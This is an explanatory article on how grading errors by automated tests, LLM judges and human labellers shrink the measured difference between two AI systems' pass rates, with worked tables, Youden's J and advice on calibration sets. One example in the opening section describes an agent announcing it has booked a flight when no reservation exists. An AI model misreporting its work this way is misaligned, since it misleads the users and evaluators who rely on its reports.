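# How grading errors shrink the measured difference between two AI systems and raise the number of test items needed

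## Pass rates, graders and the two kinds of grading error

Developers and researchers often compare two AI systems by running both on a set of test items and measuring each system's pass rate, the share of items it passes. An item may be a mathematics question, a bug in a code repository or a request that the system should refuse. They treat the difference between the pass rates as the difference between the systems, and Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) note in *Balanced Accuracy* that such figures inform decisions about which models to release. A grader, either a person or a program, decides whether each answer passes, and some of those decisions are wrong. If the error rates are the same for both systems, the measured difference is on average smaller than the true one, and an evaluator needs more items to detect it.

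Here, a grader is whatever marks an answer pass or fail. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the usual kinds. An automated test is code that checks an answer, for example by comparing it with a stored string or running a submitted program against unit tests. It is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it tends to fail valid answers that don't match the expected pattern. An LLM judge is a large language model that reads the answer, often alongside a rubric, and returns a verdict. It can handle open-ended answers, but its verdicts may change from one run to the next. Human annotators are the most trusted graders, but also the slowest and most expensive.

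All graders make mistakes. Anthropic's guide describes a task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computer tasks, that asked for a script without saying where to save it. The tests looked for the script in one particular place, so an agent could do the work properly and still fail. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but the test marked it as a failure. A grader can also pass work that should fail. For example, an agent might announce that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, and a grader that checks only the announcement will pass it.

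A grader's verdict is an error when it differs from the true outcome, which is the pass or fail that the evaluator wants to capture. Careful human review usually establishes the true outcome. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, treat human judgment as the truth and assume that people either agree or have a protocol for settling disagreements. This assumption may not always hold, since experts may well differ over questions such as whether a research report is comprehensive. A single annotator working through a long queue is better treated as another grader, with their own error rates.

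### The two-by-two table

Suppose a grader marks 100 answers for which an evaluator already has the true outcomes. Every answer falls into one of four cells.

| | Truly passes | Truly fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes it | 36 | 18 (false passes) | 54 |
| Grader fails it | 4 (false fails) | 42 | 46 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

A false pass is a bad answer that the grader accepts, and a false fail is a good answer that it rejects. Medical statisticians use the same layout, which Cappelleri and Chambers (2021) call a validation table in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*. They use it to compare the patients a questionnaire classes as responding to a drug with those who truly respond.

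Two rates describe the grader. Sensitivity (Se) is the probability that it passes an answer that truly passes, here 36 out of 40, or 0.9. Specificity (Sp) is the probability that it fails an answer that truly fails, here 42 out of 60, or 0.7. Each rate uses only one column of the table, so neither changes just because the share of good answers changes.

The grader's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are correct, lacks this property. In the table it is 78%. If the same grader judged 90 good answers and 10 bad ones, it would get about 81 of the good and 7 of the bad right, for an accuracy of 88%. Its accuracy would be higher only because more of the answers are good, and it grades good answers more reliably than bad ones.

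Youden's J combines the two rates into one number:

J = Se + Sp − 1

For the grader in the table, J = 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6. J is also the rate at which the grader passes good answers minus the rate at which it passes bad ones: Se − (1 − Sp) = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A perfect grader has J = 1.

When J is 0, good and bad answers are equally likely to pass, so a verdict gives no information about whether an answer is good. This is true of a grader that tosses a coin, and of one that passes everything, which has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Lee and colleagues use the second case to show that the reported pass rate can be 100% whatever the true rate is. When J is below 0, bad answers pass more often than good ones. The verdicts still carry information, and swapping them turns a J of −0.6 into 0.6. In practice, a clearly negative J probably points to a mistake in the set-up, such as reversed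 labels.

Real LLM judges cover much of the range between useless and perfect. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, on other models' answers to mathematics and biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The estimates of J ranged from 0.09 to 0.67.

The statistician W. J. Youden proposed the index for medical tests in *Index for rating diagnostic tests* (1950). He argued that doctors need an objective way to rate these tests because none separates the sick from the healthy without error. The philosopher C. S. Peirce had already published the formula in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions* (1884), prompted by a dispute over tornado forecasts that Murphy (1996) describes in *The Finley Affair*. J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps had reported tornado forecasts that were right 96.6% of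 the time, but a critic soon pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley had predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes and raised 72 false alarms on the 2,752 occasions without one. Peirce's formula gives these forecasts a score of 0.523.

Accuracy can mislead in the same way when someone is choosing an LLM judge. Collot and colleagues compare two candidate judges on 1,000 answers, of which 8.3% broke a safety rule. One judge had higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) but lower J (0.49 against 0.61). Its accuracy was higher largely because it did well on the harmless answers, which made up most of the set.

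Peirce also interpreted the index as the share of forecasts made by an infallible method when a random method makes the rest. The grader in the table, with a J of 0.6, has the same error rates as a hypothetical grader that looks up the true outcome for 60% of answers and guesses on the other 40%, with a 75% chance of guessing "pass". Good answers then pass at a rate of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9, and bad ones at 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, as in the table.

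### From the true pass rate to the reported one

Let p be a system's true pass rate and p' the pass rate that the grader reports on average. Pass verdicts come from two places. A fraction p of the answers truly pass, and the grader passes these with probability Se. The remaining fraction, 1 − p, truly fail, and the grader passes these with probability 1 − Sp. Adding the two gives

p' = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

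and collecting the terms in p gives

p' = J × p + (1 − Sp)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) has the same equation under the name "classical misclassification relationship". The equation describes a straight line with slope J. The line rises from 1 − Sp, the false-pass rate, which is the score of a system that gets everything wrong, to Se, the score of a system that gets everything right.

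Lee and colleagues use Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.7 as an illustration, which gives p' = 0.6p + 0.3. A true pass rate of 40% is then reported as 54%, as in the table's first row, and a system that gets every item wrong is reported at 30%. Strong systems are scored too low, with a true 90% reported as 84% and a true 100% as 90%. Weak systems gain because the grader passes some of their many bad answers by mistake. Strong systems have few bad answers, so they lose more from good answers failed by mistake than they gain from bad ones passed.

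Somewhere in between, the reported rate is correct. Setting p' equal to p and solving gives

p = (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp)

which for this grader is 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. Out of 100 answers from a system at that level, the grader wrongly fails 7.5 of the 75 good ones on average and wrongly passes 7.5 of the 25 bad ones. The total comes out right even though 15% of the verdicts are wrong. The crossover is also the rate at which Peirce's imaginary guesser says "pass", and this is no coincidence: the guesses pull every system's score toward 75%, and only a system already there stays put.

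J alone does not determine the crossover. *Binary diagnostic tests*, a chapter of course notes on medical testing, points out that a sensitivity of 0.7 with a specificity of 0.9 also gives J = 0.6. Swapping the two rates moves the crossover from 75% to 25%, so the stricter grader understates true pass rates between 25% and 75%, which the lenient grader overstates.

A longer test does not close the gap between p and p', because the gap is a systematic error. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* distinguishes random error, which a larger study reduces, from systematic error, which would remain in an infinitely large one. Testing on a million items would give an evaluator a very precise estimate of p' but would not reveal p.

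### Grading two systems

Grading error is non-differential when Se and Sp are each the same for both systems, and differential when either rate differs between them. Cappelleri and Chambers define the terms this way for the two arms of a drug trial, and the definitions apply unchanged here. For example, an LLM judge that passes wrong answers more readily when they are long would make differential errors if one system wrote longer answers than the other.

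In Fiedler's biology data, with Gemma 4 31B as the judge, J was about 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. This gap was too large to put down to chance. Since J depends only on Se and Sp, at least one of them must have differed between the two models' answers.

Grading error is non-differential when the grader's error rate on good answers is the same for both systems, and so is its error rate on bad answers. The total number of mistakes can still differ if the systems have different true pass rates. The grader with Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.7 gets 22 verdicts in 100 wrong for a system with a true pass rate of 40%, and 12 in 100 wrong for one at 90%.

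The evaluator must also choose between a paired design, in which both systems answer the same items and the evaluator compares them item by item, and a separate design, in which each system gets its own set. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this to exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's exam may just have been easier. The same ten-point gap on a single exam is stronger evidence that one student is better.

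Even with a perfect grader, a measured pass rate depends on which items are in the test. The standard error is roughly how far a measured pass rate typically lands from the value that an endless supply of similar items would give. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n) for a pass rate p on n independent items. With 100 items and a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 points, so a lead of 52% to 50% is very little evidence of a real difference. If the two systems are tested on separate sets of items, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. A paired design, which tests both systems on the same items, usually gives a smaller standard error because systems tend to find the same items hard.

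The significance level of a statistical test is the probability that the test reports a difference when there is none, and it is usually set at 5%. Power is the probability that the test detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. Miller's worked example uses 80% power, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing the difference.

### A running example

The calculations from here on use the same two systems, A and B. Their true outcomes on a shared set of items are as follows.

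| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 60% | 10% | 70% |
| A fails | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| Total | 65% | 35% | 100% |

A's true pass rate is 70% and B's is 65%, a true difference of 5 points. On 15% of the items, one system passes and the other fails. This share is called the discordance, and these items account for the whole difference. With no grading error, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.2 points if both systems took the same 1,000 items (a paired design), and about 2.1 points if each took a separate set of 1,000.

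The grader in the example has Se = Sp = 0.9 for both systems, so its errors are non-differential and J = 0.8. Both systems' true pass rates are above the grader's crossover of 50%, so it understates both. On average, it reports 66% for A and 62% for B.

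## How the measured difference shrinks

In the running example, A leads B by 5 points, but the grader reports 66% for A and 62% for B, a lead of only 4 points. The relation between true and reported pass rates explains the missing point. If the grader's error rates are the same for both systems, it reports on average

p'A = J × pA + (1 − Sp)

p'B = J × pB + (1 − Sp)

The false-pass term, 1 − Sp, is the same in both lines, so it disappears when one line is subtracted from the other. This leaves

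Δ' = J × Δ

The expected observed difference is the true difference multiplied by Youden's J, here 0.8 × 5 = 4 points. Statisticians call this shrinking attenuation.

System A gives 5 more good answers than system B in every 100, and 5 fewer bad ones. The grader passes 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, so replacing one bad answer with a good one adds 0.8 passes on average. A's 5 extra good answers therefore give it an average of 4 more passes than B per 100 answers.

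The pass rates do not appear in the formula, so a grader with J = 0.8 shrinks a 5-point lead to 4 points whether the two systems score around 20% or around 90%. Any grader with J = 0.6, lenient or strict, would shrink it to 3 points. If the judges that Fiedler tested made equal errors on both systems, they would shrink a 5-point lead to between about half a point and 3.4 points.

### Origins in epidemiology

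Epidemiologists faced this problem when they used imperfect diagnoses to compare disease rates between groups, and Bross examined it in *Misclassification in 2 × 2 Tables* (1954). According to Lawrence and Taylor's summary of the result, equal misclassification in two groups makes a statistical test less likely to detect a real association but does not change its rate of false alarms.

The formula itself appears in a 1956 paper by Rubin, Rosenbaum and Cobb on using interview data in field studies. Gullen, Bearman and Johnson (1968), in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies*, credit them with it and restate it as

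P'1 − P'2 = (P1 − P2) × (1 − φ − θ)

Here P1 and P2 are the true disease rates in two populations, such as New York and Chicago, and P'1 and P'2 are the apparent rates. φ is the share of sick people the study classes as healthy, and θ is the share of healthy people it classes as sick. If we read "sick" as "passes", φ is 1 − Se and θ is 1 − Sp, so the last bracket is Youden's J.

Gullen and colleagues' result requires that both error rates be the same in the two populations and that every person be assigned to the correct population. They also work out what happens when some people are assigned to the wrong population, as when heart disease researchers record some smokers as non-smokers. If the groups are equal in size and every kind of error has a 10% rate, the measured difference falls from 0.8 of the true difference to 0.64, which is 0.8 squared. This rarely matters in evaluations of AI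 systems, because evaluators nearly always know which system wrote which answer. But if a logging fault swapped the system labels on a tenth of the answers, A's 5-point lead would shrink to 3.2 points instead of 4.

Collot and colleagues restated the relation for LLM judges in 2025, describing the judge as a "linear filter" that scales down the true difference. They also assume that the judge's error rates are the same for every model. They conclude that an evaluator choosing among several judges should pick the one with the highest J. They tested this in 100,000 simulated scenarios, each with three judges and five models. In 75% of scenarios, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy, which is J rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was the one that ranked the models best. Choosing by ordinary accuracy found the best judge in 67.5% of scenarios.

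### The paired design, cell by cell

In a paired design, the difference between the pass rates is the share of items that only A passes minus the share that only B passes. In the running example, the true shares are 10% and 5%.

Suppose the grader's errors on the two answers to an item are independent given the true outcomes. The grader can then score any of the four kinds of item as a win for A or for B.

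| True outcome | Share of items | Grader passes only A | Grader passes only B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 60% | 0.9 × 0.1 × 60% = 5.4% | 0.1 × 0.9 × 60% = 5.4% |
| Only A passes | 10% | 0.9 × 0.9 × 10% = 8.1% | 0.1 × 0.1 × 10% = 0.1% |
| Only B passes | 5% | 0.1 × 0.1 × 5% = 0.05% | 0.9 × 0.9 × 5% = 4.05% |
| Both fail | 25% | 0.1 × 0.9 × 25% = 2.25% | 0.9 × 0.1 × 25% = 2.25% |
| Total | 100% | 15.8% | 11.8% |

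In the top row, for example, both answers are good. The grader reports a win for A if it correctly passes A's answer (probability 0.9) and wrongly fails B's (probability 0.1).

The A-only share rises from 10% to 15.8% and the B-only share from 5% to 11.8%, so the difference falls from 5 points to 4. Items on which the systems truly tie produce as many false wins for A as for B, and these cancel. If a and b are the true A-only and B-only shares, what remains is

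Δ' = (a − b) × [Se × Sp − (1 − Se) × (1 − Sp)]

The square bracket multiplies out to Se + Sp − 1, which is J. Grading errors therefore multiply the true paired difference by J, just as they do with separate sets of items.

Meanwhile, the discordance rises from 15% to 27.6%. More than half of the measured discordance, 15.3 of the 27.6 points, comes from items on which the systems truly tie. The smaller measured lead and the higher discordance both raise the number of items the comparison needs.

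The assumption of independent errors affects the discordance but not the difference. A faulty test may well fail both systems' good answers for the same reason, as the Terminal-Bench task would if both systems saved their scripts somewhere unexpected. Suppose the grader's errors always coincide on truly tied items and stay independent on the rest. The tied items then produce no false wins, so the A-only share is 8.15% and the B-only share is 4.15%. The difference is still 4 points, but the discordance is 12.3%, below the true figure.

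### What survives the shrinking

As long as J is positive and the errors are non-differential, the expected difference keeps its direction. Gullen and colleagues point out that keeping each error rate below 50% is sufficient for this but not necessary. One of the judges in Collot and colleagues' paper caught only 20% of the answers that broke a rule but never flagged an answer that didn't, so its J was 0.2. With this judge, a true difference of 10 points would shrink to 2, but the better system would still come out ahead on average.

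When the true difference is zero, equal grading errors also leave the expected difference at zero, since J × 0 = 0. This is why Bross found no effect on the rate of false alarms. An evaluator who finds a statistically significant lead with a noisy grader therefore has no reason to discount it because of these errors alone.

Grading errors shrink the measured difference only on average. In a single study, the measured difference can be larger than the real one, although Gullen and colleagues write that classification error never has this effect. *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects* (Jurek, Greenland and colleagues, 2005) explains that even if a procedure has the same error probabilities in both groups, the errors it makes in one study will usually be somewhat uneven by chance. Sampling variation can also push the estimate up.

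Jurek and colleagues simulated studies in which an exposure multiplied the risk of a disease by 1.5 and people's exposure was classified with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8. When half the people were exposed and the unexposed had a 1% risk, the estimates averaged 1.28 instead of 1.5. But 19% of the 10,000 simulated studies gave an estimate above 1.5, and 9% gave one below 1, which would make the exposure look protective. These errors were in the exposure, but *Information bias*, a chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), gives the same warning about errors in the outcome.

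In the running example, A's measured lead would exceed the true 5 points in about a quarter of paired evaluations with 1,000 items. So an evaluator who measures a 6-point lead with a noisy grader can't conclude that the true lead is at least 6 points.

When grading error rates differ between the two systems (differential error), the measured difference is no longer guaranteed to shrink, even on average. *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference Between Two Proportions*, a study of medical screening, found that most of the bias at realistic error levels came from false positives, especially the difference between the two groups' false-positive rates.

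### Ratios and odds

Evaluators sometimes report a relative difference instead of a difference in points, such as that one system passes 8% more items than another or fails half as often. These measures also shrink towards no difference when the errors are equal, but not by the factor J.

| Measure, A compared with B | True value | Expected value from the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in pass rates | 5 points | 4 points |
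| Ratio of pass rates | 70/65 = 1.077 | 66/62 = 1.065 |
| Ratio of failure rates | 30/35 = 0.857 | 34/38 = 0.895 |
| Odds ratio | 1.26 | 1.19 |

The odds of passing are the pass rate divided by the failure rate, and the odds ratio is A's odds divided by B's. In this example, the measured ratio of pass rates is 84% as far from 1 as the true ratio, while the figure is about 74% for both the ratio of failure rates and the odds ratio. These percentages would change with other pass rates, even with the same grader.

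The false-pass term is responsible. It cancels in a subtraction, but in a ratio it stays on both the top and the bottom:

p'A / p'B = [J × pA + (1 − Sp)] / [J × pB + (1 − Sp)]

Adding the same amount to both parts of a fraction moves it towards 1, and moves it further when the amount is large compared with the pass rates. If specificity is perfect, the added term is zero and J equals Se. The grader then passes the same fraction of each system's good answers, and that fraction cancels in the ratio. Cappelleri and Chambers give the example of a drug that helps 80% of patients and a control treatment that helps 40%. A questionnaire with perfect specificity that missed half of the patients who were helped would report 40% and 20%. The ratio would still be 2, but the difference would halve. The odds ratio would fall from 6 to about 2.7, because it also uses the failure rates, which would include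 the patients the questionnaire missed.

False positives distort the ratio between two rates most when the event is rare. In *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage*, Moore, Amin and colleagues (2014) examined studies that match names across databases to find out who has died or fallen ill. In their example, an event happens to 10% of one group and 5% of another. Matching with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 gives rates of 13.5% and 9.25%. The difference shrinks to 85% of its true size, as J = 0.85 implies, but the ratio drops further, from 2 to 1.46. When the true rates are 1% and 0.5%, even a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.999 reduce the ratio to 1.83, although the difference barely changes.

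Cappelleri and Chambers found a larger gap in a trial of sildenafil (Viagra). According to a questionnaire, 48% of the men on the drug and 14% of those on a placebo had normal function after 12 weeks. Correcting for the questionnaire's sensitivity of 0.97 and specificity of 0.88 changed these rates to 43% and 2%. The difference grew from 34 points to 41, while the ratio rose from 3.5 to nearly 19. The corrected ratio is fragile because the corrected placebo rate amounts to fewer than three men.

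A claim such as "half as many violations" is especially vulnerable to this problem because it states a ratio of rare events. In a safety test, a violation is an answer that should fail, and a false violation is a harmless answer that the grader fails by mistake. The measured ratio of violation rates matches the true ratio only when there are no false violations, which in the terms used here means perfect sensitivity.

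Suppose one system breaks the rules in 2% of its answers and another in 1%. A grader that catches 90% of violations and flags 2% of harmless answers will flag 3.76% and 2.88% of their answers on average. The safer system commits half as many violations but appears to commit only 23% fewer. If the same grader flagged half as many answers from one system as from another, the true gap could be even larger. It would flag 2% of answers from a system with no violations at all, and about 4% from a system with a true rate of 2.3%.

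CTSpedia's *Example of Misclassification Bias* advises medical researchers who want an accurate ratio to use the most specific cutoff, the one that produces the fewest false positives. Collot and colleagues advise evaluators to use the cutoff that maximises J. The two recommendations can conflict. In their example, Collot and colleagues prefer a judge that catches 25% of violations and flags 2.5% of harmless answers to one that catches 20% and raises no false alarms, because the first has a higher J (0.225 against 0.2). If two systems had true violation rates of 20% and 10%, the preferred judge would report 7% and 4.75%, while the other would report 4% and 2%. The preferred judge preserves slightly more of the difference, but only the other preserves the two-to-one ratio. An evaluator should probably decide whether to report the difference or the ratio before choosing a judge or its cutoff.

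### Three or more score levels

Many LLM judges give a score, say from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 5, instead of a pass or a fail. Such a judge can put two systems in the wrong order even if it treats every system alike. Gullen and colleagues left the case of more than two classes open, but they were too optimistic in expecting the formula to extend to it in a reasonable way and keep its reassuring features.

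Suppose a judge scores answers from two systems, C and D, on a scale where 1 means wrong, 2 means partly right and 3 means fully right. It gives the correct score to every wrong or fully right answer, but it gives a 1 to 80% of partly right answers.

| | True share of 1s, 2s and 3s | True mean | Judge's share of 1s, 2s and 3s | Judge's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10%, 80%, 10% | 2.0 | 74%, 16%, 10% | 1.36 |
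| D | 60%, 0%, 40% | 1.8 | 60%, 0%, 40% | 1.8 |

C is better, but the judge scores D well above it, and testing more items would only make the wrong result look more certain. The judge's average score rises unevenly with answer quality, from 1 for wrong answers to 1.2 for partly right ones and 3 for fully right ones. The judge shrinks the first step to 0.2 points and stretches the second to 1.8, and C gained most of its quality on the first. With pass/fail grading there is only one step, and the judge shrinks it equally for both systems.

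An evaluator who saw only the judge's scores could not discover the mistake, because a perfect judge would produce the same scores if they were the true ones, and D would then really be better. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*. With two score levels, an evaluator without trusted labels can recover the true ranking of several systems from one judge if its error rates are the same for every system and it passes good answers more often than bad ones. With three or more score levels, there are some systems whose order the evaluator cannot recover, however many judges and items there are.

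The paper's explanation is geometric. With two levels, each system is a point on a line, placed by how often the judge passes its answers. All the points lie between the score of a system that is always wrong and the score of one that is always right. The evaluator doesn't know where those two ends are, but moving them doesn't change the order of the points. With three levels, each system is a point inside a triangle whose corners show how the judge scores answers of each true level. Many different triangles can enclose the same points, and some imply opposite rankings.

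Some rankings from a multi-level judge can still be useful despite this result. Vossler and colleagues note that some systems' scores differ so much that any plausible triangle gives the same order. Testing a wide variety of systems or knowing beforehand how the judge behaves also reduces the number of triangles that fit.

Converting the scores to pass or fail does not reliably solve the problem. If 2 and 3 both count as a pass, C truly passes 90% of items and D 40%, but the judge passes only 26% of C's answers while still passing 40% of D's. Its sensitivity is 0.29 for C and 1 for D, because most of C's good answers are only partly right, and the judge scores such answers too low. Merging levels has made error rates that were equal for the two systems unequal, a danger that Jurek and colleagues describe for exposure categories in epidemiology. Counting only a 3 as a pass removes the problem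 in this example, but an evaluator would have to know which answers the judge tends to misgrade to choose that pass mark.

An evaluator can use trusted labels to estimate how often the judge gives each score to answers of each true level. Lee and colleagues show that an evaluator who knows these rates can usually work out the true distribution of scores. Judges with more score levels require more labelling, because a pass-or-fail judge has two error rates to estimate, a three-level judge has six and a five-level judge has twenty.

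## Measuring a grader's sensitivity and specificity

To estimate a pass-or-fail grader's sensitivity, specificity and J, an evaluator assembles a calibration set of answers that have both a trusted label and the grader's verdict, then counts how many of the good answers the grader passed and how many of the bad ones it failed. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates an LLM judge's error rates this way from a small labelled set. The arithmetic is simple, but choosing the answers and getting trustworthy labels are hard.

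### Building the calibration set

The answers should be drawn at random from the test, because a grader's error rates vary with the task. In Fiedler's data, when Gemma 4 31B graded Gemma 3 12B's answers, its J was 0.64 in mathematics but only 0.18 in biology. About half the answers should come from each system, so that the evaluator can later check whether the grader errs equally on both.

The grader should mark these answers under the same conditions as the test, which for an LLM judge means the same model version, prompt and treatment of missing verdicts. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, adding worked examples to the prompt changed how readily judges called an answer a violation and did not always improve their agreement with people. For one of the judges, Fanar, a safety filter often blocked its verdicts on the answers that broke the rules. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025),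 in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 LLM judges check feedback on students' programs and found that about 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unusable. An evaluator who drops such cases from the calibration set but counts them as fails in the test will have the wrong error rates.

People then label every answer without seeing the grader's verdict. A labeller who sees it may defer to it, which makes the grader seem more accurate than it is. Hiding which system wrote each answer is also sensible, since a labeller may favour one system.

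The set needs enough good answers and enough bad ones. In the running example, 67.5% of the two systems' answers truly pass, so a random 200 would contain about 135 good answers and 65 bad ones. If the systems passed 95% of items, only about 10 of the 200 would be bad, and the estimate of specificity would depend entirely on those 10. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, point out that nobody knows which answers are bad until people review them, so finding more bad ones may take extra screening.

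Using the grader's verdicts to choose which answers people label distorts the estimates of both sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the grader in the running example marks 1,000 answers, passing 640 and failing 360. People label all 360 fails but only 64 of the passes, one in ten. The labelled set then holds about 128 good answers, of which the grader passed 61, and about 296 bad ones, of which it failed 293. Sensitivity appears to be 0.47 and specificity 0.99, so J appears to be 0.46 when it is really 0.8. Counting each labelled pass ten times corrects the estimates. Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias, and Choi and colleagues warn that it also arises when evaluators use a model's stated confidence to decide which of its answers to review.

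### How many labels J needs

The good and bad answers are separate samples, so their binomial variances, which Lee and colleagues also use, simply add:

SE(J) = √[Se(1 − Se)/m1 + Sp(1 − Sp)/m0]

m1 is the number of true passes in the calibration set and m0 is the number of true fails. If a grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, then 100 true passes and 100 true fails give J a standard error of 0.042 and a 95% interval of about 0.72 to 0.88. Over that range, a true lead of 5 points would shrink to between 3.6 and 4.4 points.

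| True passes | True fails | 95% interval for J |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | ±0.08 |
| 135 | 65 | ±0.09 |
| 190 | 10 | ±0.19 |
| 400 | 400 | ±0.04 |

The top three rows all use 200 labels. A moderate imbalance costs little, but a severe one more than doubles the interval.

An even split is best when the two error rates are equal. Otherwise the ideal ratio of good answers to bad is √[Se(1 − Se)] to √[Sp(1 − Sp)], which puts more labels on the kind of answer the grader judges less reliably. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.7, this means about three bad answers to every good one. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the rates roughly from a pilot of about ten answers of each kind, then dividing up the remaining labels. Their rule for dividing them also takes account of the systems' pass rate, because it is designed to make the corrected score precise rather than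 J.

The formula understates uncertainty when the grader makes no mistakes in the sample. If the grader correctly fails all 30 bad answers, the estimated specificity is 1 and its estimated uncertainty is zero. But a grader that wrongly passes 10% of bad answers would make no errors on 30 of them about 4% of the time. To avoid this problem, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary incorrect verdict to each count, which turns 30 out of 30 into 31 out of 32.

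It can also understate the uncertainty if the set contains both systems' answers to the same items, because a confusing item may cause errors on both. A bootstrap avoids this. The evaluator draws whole items at random from the calibration set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, then recomputes J. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much J varies. Fiedler's bootstrap interval for the weakest judge, whose estimated J was 0.09, ran from −0.06 to 0.25, so its verdicts may have carried no information.

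### Choosing between graders

Many evaluators validate a grader by its accuracy, F1 score or Cohen's kappa. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the grader's flags that are right) and recall (the share of true violations that it flags). Kappa measures how far the agreement between grader and label exceeds chance, as a fraction of the largest possible excess. All three measures depend on the mix of good and bad answers in the calibration set. For example, a grader with Se = Sp = 0.9 has a kappa of 0.8 when half the answers are good and 0.43 when 95% are.

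Collot and colleagues compare two safety judges on 1,000 answers. Accuracy, F1 and kappa are all higher for the judge with the lower J. The F1 and kappa values below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Catches 76% of violations, flags 15% of harmless answers | Catches 57% of violations, flags 8% of harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
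| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The judge with the lower J misses 16 more violations but raises 64 fewer false alarms. It makes 48 fewer errors overall because the set contains so many harmless answers (917).

Jain and colleagues' judges are a more extreme case. Only about 7.5% of the feedback in their data was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would be about 92.5% accurate. Most of the 14 judges came close to that, passing over 96% of the valid feedback but catching less than 25% of the invalid, so their J was below 0.25. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any judge, and caught 53.5% of the invalid. Its J was higher, at 0.37, even though its accuracy was only about 82%.

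Agreement and kappa together do not determine a grader's sensitivity and specificity. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, reports 86.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.71 between its LLM judge and six annotators. A lenient judge with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.70 could produce both figures, and so could a strict judge with a sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.95. Publishing the two-by-two table of counts would let readers calculate the judge's actual rates.

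In Collot and colleagues' simulation, choosing by J identified the best judge more often than choosing by accuracy did. Choosing by F1 did worse than either, with a success rate of 61.7%. Choosing by J also lost about half as much ranking accuracy, on average, as choosing by accuracy. However, the simulation drew each judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate at random between 0 and 1, so half of its judges flagged harmless answers more often than violations. Real candidates are rarely so bad and rarely differ so much, so choosing between them is probably harder.

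Even so, the highest J is not always best, because a grader's counts also vary by chance, and some graders' counts vary more than others'. With separate test sets and systems of similar quality, the number of items that a comparison needs is roughly proportional to

q(1 − q) / J²

where q is the share of answers that the grader passes. The same term appears in Choi and colleagues' variance formula. For the two judges in the table, it comes to 0.418 and 0.425, so the large gap in J is worth less than 2% in items.

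In Collot and colleagues' other example, the ranking reverses, and the judge with the higher J needs more items. When 20% of answers are violations, the term is 1.29 for that judge (J = 0.225) and 0.96 for the judge they reject (J = 0.2), which never raises a false alarm. The rejected judge would need about 25% fewer items because its count has no noise from false alarms.

An evaluator choosing among several graders can compute this term for each at the pass rate expected in the test and pick the grader with the smallest value. This amounts to ranking the graders by the correlation between verdict and true outcome at that pass rate. If two graders have similar values, the one with the higher J is safer, because differences in a grader's error rates between the two systems distort the comparison more when J is low.

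### When the labels are wrong

Human labels contain mistakes too, and their effect depends on whether the grader makes the same ones. Suppose first that it doesn't: among answers with the same true outcome, a labelling error makes a grading error neither more nor less likely. Let PPV be the share of "pass" labels that are right and NPV the share of "fail" labels that are right. The grader then passes

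Se × PPV + (1 − Sp) × (1 − PPV)

of the answers labelled "pass", and

Se × (1 − NPV) + (1 − Sp) × NPV

of those labelled "fail". Subtracting the second expression from the first gives

apparent J = J × (PPV + NPV − 1)

Labelling errors shrink the measured difference between the grader's pass rates on answers labelled good and answers labelled bad, just as grading errors shrink the measured difference between two systems. In the running example, a labeller who is right 95% of the time on both good and bad answers would reduce the measured J from 0.8 to 0.70.

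Labelling errors lower the measured J much more when bad answers are rare. If 95 of 100 answers are good, the same labeller would, on average, wrongly fail 4.75 good ones and correctly fail 4.75 bad ones. Half of the "fail" labels would be wrong, and a J of 0.8 would be measured as 0.40. A second person should therefore check every "fail" label in such a set, regardless of the grader's verdict. This takes little time because there are so few.

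Shared errors instead make the grader look more accurate than it is. Suppose half the answers in a set are good, the grader is right 90% of the time and the labeller is right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, the grader's J of 0.8 appears as 0.72. If the labeller errs only where the grader does, it appears as 0.90, because the evaluator counts each shared mistake as a correct verdict. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not remove this bias.

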